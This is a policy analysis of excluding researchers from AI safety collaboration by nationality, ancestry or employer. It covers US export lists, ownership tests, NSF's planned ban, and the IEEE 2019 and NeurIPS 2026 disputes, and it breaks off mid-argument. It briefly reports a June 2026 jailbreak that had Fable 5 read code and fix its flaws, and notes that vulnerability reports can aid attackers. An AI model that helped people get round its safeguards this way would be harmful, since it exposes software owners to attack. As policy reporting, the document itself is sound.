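# Excluding Researchers from AI Safety Collaboration Because of Their Company's Country or Owners: Fairness and Effectiveness

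## What exclusion means: who is kept out, of what, and on what ground

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. Much of this work involves people at different companies and in different countries. Researchers read and review each other's papers, build tests together, warn one another of attacks and sometimes let outsiders examine a model before its release. The term "AI safety collaboration" covers all of these activities. Governments, funders, conferences and AI companies increasingly decide who may take part based on the home country of a researcher's employer or the researcher's citizenship. Most disputes over these decisions concern the United States and China.

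Suppose a safety researcher at a Chinese AI company asks a team in California or London if she can join its project on detecting deception in language models. Nobody would object on principle if the team turned her down because it had no money or thought her work was weak. The dispute is about refusals based on her country, her ancestry or the company that pays her. Her own government may also restrict her. Chinese authorities require people who work on strategically important AI at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, which cites a Bloomberg report.

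### The grounds for refusal

At least six different facts could carry the refusal, and the phrase "Chinese researcher" runs them together.

Nationality means citizenship. Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, licence exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers nationals of China. The least selective use of nationality so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called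 the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cited a source who said officials had suggested banning foreign nationals from working on such models as part of an earlier executive order, but the ban never reached a draft.

Ethnic or national origin means a person's ancestry or birthplace, which stays the same if they change citizenship. It has entered the debate largely through the China Initiative, a programme of the first Trump administration against economic espionage. The programme ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China, a news magazine.

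The remaining grounds concern the employer. A team may object to a particular organisation because of what it does, for instance a university that the Chinese military runs. It may also object to the country where a company has its headquarters, or to the company's owners. Headquarters and owners are often in the same country, but not when a Chinese parent sets up a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic complained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from regions where it does not offer its products were still using them through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. It therefore adopted an ownership test that bars entities more than half owned by companies from those regions, "regardless of where they operate", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). "Company origin" here means headquarters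 and ownership (or state control) taken together.

Finally, the employer may be on a restricted-party list, a US government list of organisations or people with whom some dealings are limited. Being listed differs from company origin because it applies to a specific organisation. These lists omit most Chinese companies and include many non-Chinese parties.

### Four researchers

These distinctions matter because different grounds exclude different people. The table shows which grounds would exclude each of four researchers, assuming that the organisation deciding is American and is worried about China. The American in California and the Frenchman in Paris have no Chinese family background.

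| Researcher | Nationality | Ethnic or national origin | Particular employer | Headquarters | Ownership | Restricted-party list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen at a US laboratory | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| US citizen at a Chinese company's California office | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the company |
| French citizen at Huawei in Paris | Only under a rule against all foreigners | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
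| Chinese-born US citizen at a university | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Rules about employers do not exclude the Chinese citizen at the US laboratory, because her company is American and may be the one whose models the rules protect. Yet she needs a licence for controlled technology that the colleague at the next desk can open without one, and the June 2026 order locked her out altogether. Her situation is common. Just Security cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, though the count does not show how many have since become citizens elsewhere.

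The US citizen in California faces no barrier based on her citizenship or birthplace, and the deemed-export rule does not apply to her. But Anthropic's ownership test excludes her employer, so she loses access through her job. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, noted that the test could affect firms including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. She could regain access by changing jobs, unlike the Chinese citizen at the US laboratory.

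Nearly all of these restrictions affect the French researcher at Huawei. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. Huawei was among the companies affected, though the organisers withdrew the rule after four days. A nationality rule aimed at China would not cover him, but the June order covered foreigners of every country, so it would have applied to him and to a French engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

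No formal ground based on passport or employer applies to the Chinese-born US citizen at a university. If somebody keeps her out, the only ground left is her ethnic or national origin, whether or not anyone admits it. However, the NeurIPS rule as first published seemed to also cover collaborators of listed institutions, so a co-author at Huawei might have been enough to bar her paper. People in her position may also withdraw before anyone refuses them. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

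A policy against "Chinese researchers" therefore has to specify its ground for exclusion. No single ground covers both the Chinese citizen at the US laboratory and the American in California, so a rule that excludes one will usually admit the other. The same ambiguity affects statistics on collaboration. MERICS's *AI entanglements*, a study by a German institute that researches China, counted 36,951 English-language AI papers between 2017 and 2022 with at least one author at a Chinese institution and one at a European institution. It also found that many of the "European" authors were probably Chinese nationals studying or doing research in Europe. If authors were classified by nationality instead, a good part of that international collaboration would look like Chinese scientists working with each other.

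### What passes between collaborators

Exclusion also depends on what the researcher is asking to join. Different forms of collaboration expose very different things, so it helps to order them from least to most sensitive.

A published paper contains a finished result that its authors have already decided to share with everybody, and a rule about who may publish does not stop anyone from reading it. Peer review involves a little more exchange, since reviewers see manuscripts before publication and authors get criticism from people who know the field. An author barred from review loses that criticism and the standing that acceptance brings.

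Joint research is a larger step, because partners share unfinished ideas, code and knowledge of what failed. The MERICS researchers doubted that export controls could stop published findings from spreading, and added that meaningful transfers of knowledge may also happen during the research itself. Joint research between the United States and China is already common. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has stayed there, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

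The next form of collaboration is shared evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or how it behaves. Two teams that only write test questions together share little else. A serious test of dangerous abilities also needs elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to perform at its best, and these are useful beyond testing. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction began as a prompting trick, raised performance on many tasks, and has since become part of the standing instructions of some commercial models. Joint testing exercises may also give each partner access to the other's testing systems and to the model under test.

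Threat and vulnerability reports describe an observed attack or a discovered weakness. The information shared is close to a set of instructions. It helps the recipient repair the weakness, but until the repair is done it would also help an attacker. These instructions can be very short. By Anthropic's account, the "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) at issue in June 2026 consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it.

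The highest level of access is to unreleased models and to weights. A researcher who can query an unreleased model can use its abilities on demand, often with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. Companies tightly restrict this access. Before June 2026, Anthropic had limited its Mythos models to about 200 organisations, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained*. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

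The order is only rough, because sensitivity depends on the subject of the work as well as the form of collaboration. In 2022, a researcher at the German military's university and colleagues at a Chinese military university published a paper on using machine learning to extract data from remote-sensing images. MERICS points out that automated targeting depends on this kind of work. Such a paper may well be more sensitive than a shared test of whether chatbots give biased answers.

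Conversation is a more basic form of contact than any of these steps, and it continues. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, relays a Politico report that staff of Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. The Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same.

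An arrangement of that kind would not require the two sides to work together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue a shared goal jointly. They use "cooperation" to cover both. Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions for AI without undertaking any joint effort. Their example of collaboration is the joint safety testing by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to examine advanced models. On these definitions, the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese heads of state to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control looks like coordination. A government can therefore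 refuse every form of collaboration listed above and still coordinate with its rival. Anyone who says that exclusion ends "cooperation with China" should specify which of the two they mean.

### Is it fair, and does it work?

Throughout the debate, people ask whether exclusion is fair to the person excluded and whether it makes anyone safer. They often answer one question when asked the other.

The June order shows how the answers can differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details but that, as far as the company understood, the government was worried about the jailbreak. If so, a foreign engineer at Anthropic who lost access that evening had done nothing to cause that worry. Whether locking her out along with every other foreigner improved security depends on whether people could find the same software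 flaws with other tools. Anthropic argued that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If that is right, the order withheld very little from anybody.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. If it were wrong and only Fable 5 could find the flaws, the order would have kept something valuable from hostile users abroad, and the answer on effectiveness would change. The engineer's complaint would still stand, because what other companies' models can do has no bearing on whether her passport was a good reason to distrust her. A burden is easier to justify when it provides some security, but to argue this is to say that the security outweighs the unfairness, which concedes that the order was unfair to her.

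The same order also produced the opposite combination. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for all of them, Americans included, until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. This treated all customers equally, but if Anthropic was right about the other models, it made nobody much safer.

There are four main positions on these questions. The first is that company origin is a sound reason to exclude researchers, because an authoritarian state can legally compel a company under its control to hand over data or help its intelligence services, whatever the individual researcher intends. The second is that exclusion by origin is unfair discrimination, because it holds people responsible for a state or a company when they have done nothing wrong themselves. The third is that AI safety needs researchers from rival countries' companies,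 because dangerous systems can do harm across borders and China has begun to build its own safety institutions. One of these is a network it launched in February 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-styled counterpart to the Western safety institutes. The fourth is that collaborations should restrict particular subjects and kinds of access, and judge each researcher by contacts and conduct, with no general rule about where researchers come from.

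## The rules that exclude by company or country, and how IEEE and NeurIPS applied them

Most US legal restrictions on research collaboration apply to named organisations, and they differ widely in what they prohibit. The law does not forbid Americans to work with Chinese researchers as such. To find out whether she may review a paper from Huawei, a conference organiser has to check which lists Huawei is on and whether any of their restrictions cover peer review. IEEE, a professional society that publishes a large share of the world's engineering research, got this wrong in 2019, as did NeurIPS in 2026. Funders and AI companies have also added rules that go further than the law.

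### Three lists and what they forbid

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send a listed party goods, software or technology covered by the US export regulations must first get a licence. *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), a note by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes the listed parties as suspected of activities that may be illegal or threaten national security. "Technology" includes know-how, so an engineer can export it by explaining it over the telephone. The restriction applies only to what passes to the listed party, so an American needs no licence to read a listed company's papers, cite them or sit on a panel with its staff, as long as she gives them nothing the regulations control.

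The SDN list, kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), is much harsher. US persons may generally have no dealings with anyone on it, including providing services. Congress exempted "information and informational materials" from the sanctions, but the Treasury has generally read this exemption as covering only finished works. Reviewing and editing a manuscript for a sanctioned organisation may therefore count as a forbidden service, so a conference has a legal reason to check its authors against this list.

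The Pentagon's Section 1260H list is named after the part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 that requires the department to name Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The department may not contract with the listed companies, but the listing does not stop a private laboratory from writing a paper with one of them.

| List | Keeper | Direct effect | Chinese AI developers the keeper has named |
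|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Licence needed to send the party controlled goods, software or technology | Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek (2019); CloudWalk (2020); Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (2025) |
| SDN list | Treasury | US persons may generally not deal with the party | None of the organisations in the other two rows |
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | The Pentagon may not contract with the company | Huawei, CloudWalk, Megvii and Tencent |

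Agencies amend these lists by notice, sometimes several times a year, so a check of a company's status is reliable only for the day it is made. Some of the best-known developers have not faced the strictest controls. At the end of 2025, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the Entity List. Commerce did list the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a year after the academy helped host a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists on AI safety in March 2024.

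The Treasury also publishes a list of Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not buy, including Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. It is easy to confuse with the SDN list because the same office publishes both. Unlike the SDN list, it does not affect who can review papers for a conference, because reviewing does not involve buying shares.

### Deemed exports and the exemptions for open research

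The lists govern dealings with organisations, whereas the deemed-export rule applies to individual foreigners inside the United States. An employer needs a licence to show a foreign employee controlled technology or source code if it would need one to send the same thing to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not cover US permanent residents or people the United States has accepted as refugees or granted asylum. The Chinese citizen at a US laboratory described earlier would therefore no longer be covered once she received a green card, even though her passport, relatives and work would not have changed.

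Two exemptions take most academic work out of the export regulations. The first covers published information, meaning unclassified technology or software that is available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. It also covers an unpublished manuscript that an author sends to co-authors, editors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, even if those people are foreign, as long as the author intends the paper to be published if it is accepted.

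The second covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The regulations do not apply to technology that arises from such research and is intended for publication. The condition about restrictions matters a good deal for AI safety because much of the work takes place inside companies or with their help. A sponsor may check that a draft does not reveal the sponsor's own trade secrets, but the research loses the exemption if the team gives the sponsor a veto over publishing the results.

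Together, the two exemptions cover most of the less sensitive collaboration between American and Chinese researchers, including papers, peer review, and joint research that everyone involved is free to publish. Confidential threat reports, unreleased model weights, and a company's private methods for drawing out a model's abilities are unpublished, so whether they need a licence depends on the particular technology and who receives it. Lending an unreleased model to a university team does not make the model exempt, because the exemption for fundamental research covers its results but not everything used to produce them.

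Neither exemption overrides the Treasury's sanctions or limits what a funder may require of the people it pays. Work that is entirely unrestricted under export law can therefore still be off limits to a particular researcher.

### Ownership tests

Ownership tests extend a restriction from a listed parent company to the firms it owns. Without them, a company could easily avoid the restriction by setting up a subsidiary under a new name. The tests need a rule for counting ownership that runs through several firms.

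Suppose a firm in Shanghai owns 60 percent of a firm in Singapore, which owns 55 percent of a firm in London. One method checks for majority ownership at each link. The Shanghai firm owns more than half of the Singapore firm, which owns more than half of the London firm, so both count as Shanghai-owned. The other method multiplies the stakes to find the Shanghai firm's economic share of the London firm: 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. By this method, the London firm is only 33 percent Shanghai-owned, well below a 50 percent threshold.

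The Treasury uses the first method for the SDN list. Under its 50 percent rule, a firm is off limits if sanctioned parties together own half or more of it. Any firm that is at least half owned by that firm is off limits too. Kharon sells ownership data for such checks, and its *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* describes the calculation as one that "resets" at each level. If the Shanghai firm were on the SDN list, Americans could not deal with the London firm either.

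Commerce's restrictions, by contrast, traditionally applied only to the listed company, and a legally separate subsidiary was exempt unless Commerce listed it too. On 30 September 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to foreign firms in which listed parties hold 50 percent or more. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) notes that BIS modelled the rule on the Treasury's test. The rule also adds up the stakes of different listed parties, so holdings of 30 and 20 percent by two companies on the Entity List would be enough.

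The rule took effect at once, but BIS suspended it weeks later, from 10 November 2025, for one year, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, the day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, which will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that during the suspension the Commerce restrictions apply only to listed parties and addresses. They therefore don't currently apply to the London firm, even if its Shanghai grandparent is on the Entity List, unless the firm acts as a front for the listed company.

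The timing does not fit the rule's purpose well. Nothing about the London firm changed between October and November 2025, and nothing about it is likely to change in January 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signalled the latest extension in September 2026 and cited efforts to secure a broader deal with China. A researcher in London could therefore lose or regain access because of trade negotiations, with no new information about her employer. The risk from such subsidiaries may still be real, since governments do trade away security measures for other things they want.

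Unlike both government rules, Anthropic's ownership test of September 2025 doesn't require the Shanghai firm to be on a list, only to have its headquarters in an unsupported region. Anthropic's test applies to ownership of more than 50 percent, held directly or indirectly, while the government rules also apply at exactly 50 percent. The Treasury's method would therefore cover a joint venture split evenly between a listed Chinese company and a British one, but Anthropic's test would not.

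| Rule | What triggers it | Threshold | Result for the London firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Shanghai firm is on the SDN list | 50 percent or more | Off limits to US persons |
| Commerce's affiliates rule | Shanghai firm is on the Entity List | 50 percent or more | Free during the suspension; licence needed if the rule returns |
| Anthropic's ownership test | Shanghai firm has its headquarters in an unsupported region | More than 50 percent | Excluded if control counts at each link; admitted if stakes are multiplied |

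Anthropic's announcement did not specify how to count an indirect stake. Its stated concern was control from unsupported regions, which favours counting each link in the ownership chain. On that reading, the London firm is excluded.

Counting link by link usually catches more firms than multiplying, but not always. Suppose the Shanghai firm holds 40 percent of the London firm directly, and 49 percent of a Singapore firm that owns the other 60 percent. Its economic share of the London firm is 40 + (0.49 × 60), or about 69 percent. But its holding in the Singapore firm is just below the threshold, so only the direct 40 percent counts and the London firm passes. A company that knows the rule can arrange its holdings this way to avoid exclusion.

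A rule based on formal ownership also misses companies controlled by other means. Kharon and the National Law Review article both note that the affiliates rule would not automatically cover a firm that a listed company runs through board seats or management rights, though BIS treats such ties as a warning sign that calls for further checks. The rule also does not cover a listed company's parent or companies in the United States. The American at a Chinese company's California office loses access to Anthropic's models under Anthropic's test, but she would lose nothing under the affiliates rule if her employer were a US subsidiary.

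If the affiliates rule returns, looking up a collaborator's name on the government's screening list will no longer be enough, because the list will not contain everyone the rule covers. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign firm will have to find out how much, and if it cannot, it will need a licence before going ahead. A large chip company can pay for that research, but a small non-profit that wants to share unpublished test software with a start-up in Singapore will probably find it simpler to choose another partner.

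Anthropic's test governs who may buy or use its services. It does not stop Anthropic's researchers from writing a paper with someone at Tencent, or anyone at Tencent from reading Anthropic's published work. But much safety research consists of running experiments on commercial models, and researchers at excluded companies cannot legitimately run them on Claude. They cannot try their own deception evaluations on it, check whether a published weakness is still there, or use it to grade other models' answers, which is now a common method. They can do all of this with models whose weights are public, so their results will describe those models better than the ones their American colleagues are most concerned about, and the two groups will find it harder to compare findings. A co-author elsewhere could run the experiments for them, but would have to consider whether doing so for an excluded company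 breaks Anthropic's terms.

### What NSF and Congress want to add

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a large part of basic research at American universities. In a letter to the research community on 8 July 2026 (NSF 26-022), it announced a ban on collaboration with organisations on US restricted-party lists. NSF considers its existing policies inadequate to the risk. The letter ends NSF's practice of weighing the risks and benefits of a collaboration, according to a news report that the Society of Environmental Journalists excerpted under the title *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

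Under the planned restrictions, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) describes them, NSF money could not go to a project whose purpose is research in collaboration with a listed entity or its employees. The senior and key people on an NSF award could not hold an appointment or position with a listed entity, accept research support from one, or collaborate with one or its employees on the funded research. Both the researchers and an official of their university would have to certify compliance when they submit a proposal.

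Because NSF's rule mentions employees, its ban also covers individuals, whatever their nationality. The French citizen at Huawei in Paris could not be a partner on an NSF project, and an American professor could lose her eligibility by holding an unpaid visiting post at a listed university. Chinese citizenship alone would not bring an employee of an American university under the ban.

NSF would also give all the lists the same effect on research, whatever their original purpose. The compliance office at the University of California, San Francisco notes that Congress and the agencies set up these lists under different laws, for different purposes and with different restrictions, but that research funders may add further conditions. Tencent's place on the Section 1260H list, for example, restricts the Pentagon's purchasing but does not stop American academics from publishing with Tencent's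 staff. Under NSF's policy, the same listing would bar those staff from any NSF-funded project, even if every result was meant for publication and exempt from export control.

Accounts of the policy disagree about how many lists it uses, partly because some count lists and others name agencies. Appendix A of the letter is definitive, and Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists there. Steptoe names seven departments and agencies that keep them. The Pentagon keeps at least two, the Section 1260H list and one under Section 1286 of an earlier defence act. The Section 1286 list names foreign institutions that the Pentagon associates with improper acquisition of research. Accounts also differ on the policy's effect, with Steptoe referring to "several prominent" Chinese universities, institutes and companies, and the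 report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists describing a ban on work with nearly all Chinese research institutions.

A disagreement about scope has larger practical consequences. Steptoe and Ohio State describe a ban on collaborating with listed entities on NSF-funded work. University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026) describes a ban on collaborating with them for the duration of the award, without limiting it to the funded project. If a professor with an NSF grant to study how image classifiers fail also writes an unrelated paper on language models with a colleague at Tencent, using her university's money, she could continue under the first description but would have to give up either the collaboration or the grant under the second. The final wording would need to settle this and define "collaboration",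 which NSF has not done. Kentucky understands NSF to be taking a broad view that may include co-authorship. Steptoe thinks it could extend to visiting scholars, shared data and perhaps even buying research tools from a listed company.

The letter announced a policy but did not itself change the conditions of anyone's grant, and it gave no effective date. NSF said it planned to introduce the ban during fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, along with a replacement for its general guide to grants, and it invited comments first. The University of Kentucky was still calling the policy "forthcoming" in a reminder to staff some time after 4 August.

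A bill in Congress would apply the same idea to research money from every federal agency. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (S. 4525 in the Senate and H.R. 8901 in the House) would prohibit recipients from using a federal research award to "enter into, support, or carry out" research collaboration with a listed entity. The Senate text is the bill as introduced. It has no legal force, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it became law, a later administration could not restore case-by-case review at NSF just by rewriting the grant guide.

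### Why organisations exclude more than they must

Over-compliance means excluding more people than the law requires, out of caution or because somebody has misread the law. The penalties encourage it. A university that certifies falsely to NSF may lose the award and face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The act covers reckless as well as deliberate falsehoods, so a professor who never checked her co-author's employer is not necessarily safe. A university that turns away a researcher it could lawfully have accepted faces no comparable penalty. Steptoe advises universities to have a central office, rather than individual faculty members, handle grant applications, and to have that office review and monitor them. The firm earns fees from this kind of work, but its reading of the incentives seems sound. Such an office also has a reason to over-comply,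 because its officials answer for every prohibited collaboration that gets through and rarely hear about permitted ones that never started.

Researchers behave the same way without any official telling them to. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes a computer science professor at an American public university as saying that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side." His research is in the public domain, where export controls hardly apply, but he is still very careful about contact with colleagues in China.

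After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, American companies were unsure whether they could still sit on technical standards committees with Huawei's engineers, and some limited their participation. In June 2020 Commerce issued a rule to make clear that companies could share certain technology on those committees without a licence. It had already cleared up a similar misunderstanding about peer review.

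### IEEE and Huawei, 2019

The US Commerce Department announced on 15 May 2019 that it was adding Huawei and dozens of its affiliates to the Entity List, and the listing took effect the next day. Many Huawei engineers were IEEE members, authors or reviewers.

On 29 May, instructions from IEEE to its journal editors began to circulate online. Editors were not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or let them handle papers while the restrictions lasted. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from the boards of two IEEE journals in protest the same day. IEEE confirmed the policy and said Huawei's staff could remain members, submit papers and speak at its conferences. On 30 May the China Computer Federation (CCF), China's main professional society for computer scientists, suspended its cooperation with IEEE's communications branch.

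On 2 June IEEE announced that the Commerce Department had given it the clarification it had requested, and that Huawei employees could again serve as reviewers and editors. It said it had adopted the stricter approach only to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk.

IEEE wrongly concluded that sending a manuscript to a Huawei reviewer required a licence. Huawei was on the Entity List, and sending controlled technology to a listed party does require one. But IEEE assumed that a manuscript's contents were controlled because an unpublished manuscript may contain advanced technical information. The regulations exempt published information, and that exemption already covers a paper submitted for open publication when it reaches the reviewer, so the Entity List's licence requirement did not apply.

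The policy ended within days of becoming public, and no Huawei author lost the right to publish. However, it singled out Huawei's engineers as people whom editors could not trust with a manuscript, even though the rule it was based on did not require this.

### NeurIPS and the sanctions link, 2026

NeurIPS made a different mistake, which was more serious for authors. On 23 March 2026 it published the handbook for its December conference. The organisers wrote that they could not accept or publish submissions from anyone on the SDN list, or from anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN" (original text quoted in Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, 2026). For the list, they linked to a US government search tool that also covered many other restrictions. Its database included AI companies such as Megvii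 and CloudWalk. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) named Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC among those shut out.

On 25 March the CCF condemned the policy as politicising academic exchange and demanded that NeurIPS restore equal rights to all institutions. It called on Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for the conference and withhold their papers. It also said it would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, which many Chinese universities use to evaluate staff and students, if NeurIPS did not correct the policy.

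On Thursday 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and announced plans to drop NeurIPS from its own list. The China Society of Image and Graphics objected too. An article from an account linked to the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific bodies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life. By then senior researchers were resigning from conference roles, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

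The heaviest penalty and the apology both came on Friday 27 March. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It would spend the money instead on Chinese conferences, or on international ones that respected the rights of Chinese scholars. CAST would also no longer count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements in applications for its own project funding, though it would still recognise their academic influence if the relevant Chinese societies evaluated them fairly.

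NeurIPS apologised on X the same day. In the text still on its website (NeurIPS, 2026), the organisers say that the linked tool covers a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than they have to follow. They blame a miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and its lawyers. They also say that they have replaced the link and that the corrected policy matches those of IEEE, the Association for Computing Machinery and previous NeurIPS conferences.

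The NeurIPS organisers named the SDN list, the only one that could plausibly oblige them to refuse a paper, but then directed readers to many other lists as well. Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii were not on the SDN list. They were on the Entity List, but that gave NeurIPS no reason to reject their papers, because the companies were sending work to the conference and the reviews concerned manuscripts meant for publication. The Treasury's list of restricted shares was also irrelevant.

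The original text also used the word "affiliated," which would have been a problem even with a better link. The Treasury extends its sanctions to firms that sanctioned parties own by half or more, and a person who represents a sanctioned company may be acting on its behalf. "Affiliated" is much vaguer than either. It could describe a minority shareholder, a former employee with a visiting title or a university that runs a joint laboratory with a sanctioned firm. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) describes uncertainty over how far the policy restricted people at sanctioned institutions in publishing, editing and reviewing. News coverage also mixed up the lists. Caixin's summary described a ban based on the SDN list that affected several Chinese technology companies, although the broader tool brought those companies in.

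Version 2026.3 of NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) covers institutional eligibility in one line, which refers authors to US State Department guidelines and names no list. The Treasury, not the State Department, administers the SDN list, so an author at a Chinese company has to follow the link and work out which restrictions apply to her. The line is less alarming than the March text, but it does not clearly state who may submit.

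The Wire China reported on 19 April that CAST had kept its measures in place after the apology. Those measures moved the burden to a much larger group. The handbook as first published threatened authors at dozens of listed Chinese organisations and their collaborators. CAST's measures applied to any Chinese scholar who sought its funding to attend NeurIPS or wanted to use a NeurIPS paper when applying for CAST projects, including scholars at universities that NeurIPS had never excluded.

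Some Chinese researchers over-complied too. CAST had not forbidden anyone to submit to NeurIPS, but a Chinese scientist who had overseen reviewers as a NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to. They feared that a submission would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher, whose co-authors worked in several regions and companies, was still undecided weeks before the May deadline. CAST and other national bodies had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make those conferences more competitive.

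It is not yet known how many Chinese researchers stayed away. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. Some ties survived, as the organising committee listed on the NeurIPS website includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from the Chinese company Ant Group. Any decline would be from a high baseline. In 2025, the year before the dispute, China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, according to an AI World analysis cited by The Wire China, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* also puts Tsinghua first among authors' affiliations, with 859 entries.

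Simply comparing the number of Chinese papers at NeurIPS in the two years could mislead, because Chinese output in computer science has been growing quickly and the number could rise even if thousands of researchers joined the boycott. Comparing China's share at NeurIPS with its share at other leading machine-learning conferences in the same year would be more informative. Counting papers separately from attendance would also help, because CAST withdrew travel money from people whose papers NeurIPS was willing to accept.

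## The case for excluding researchers by company origin

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called NSF's planned ban on listed partners "commendable and commonsense". Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reports that Moolenaar thinks the government should not fund work with "national security risks or human rights abusers", and that every agency should follow the Pentagon and NSF. NSF based the ban on the US government's existing findings about each organisation, which had concluded that these organisations warrant restrictions on national security and other foreign policy grounds.

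The White House budget office has proposed a much broader rule, due to take effect in December 2026. According to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists*, citing a Washington Post report, the rule would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to every federal agency. That 2011 law bars scientists from using NASA money for bilateral collaboration with China. The proposal drew nearly half a million comments, and about 88 percent of the 50,000 the Post analysed were negative.

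Anthropic's argument for restricting companies by ownership would exclude even a Chinese company with a spotless record. When it announced its ownership rule, Anthropic wrote that companies under control from authoritarian regions face laws that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they find this pressure hard to resist, whatever "the personal preferences of the individuals at those companies". According to The Decoder, the rule cost Anthropic an estimated low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Besides security, Anthropic was concerned that these companies could use its models to compete with American and allied companies.

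### The compulsion argument

Anthropic was writing about customers, but the same reasoning applies to research partners:

1. The Chinese state can order a company under its control to hand over what the company knows.
2. The company can neither refuse the order nor tell its foreign partners about it.
3. Whatever a researcher learns in a collaboration, her employer can get from her.
4. Therefore, the researcher's good faith does not protect what her partners share with her.

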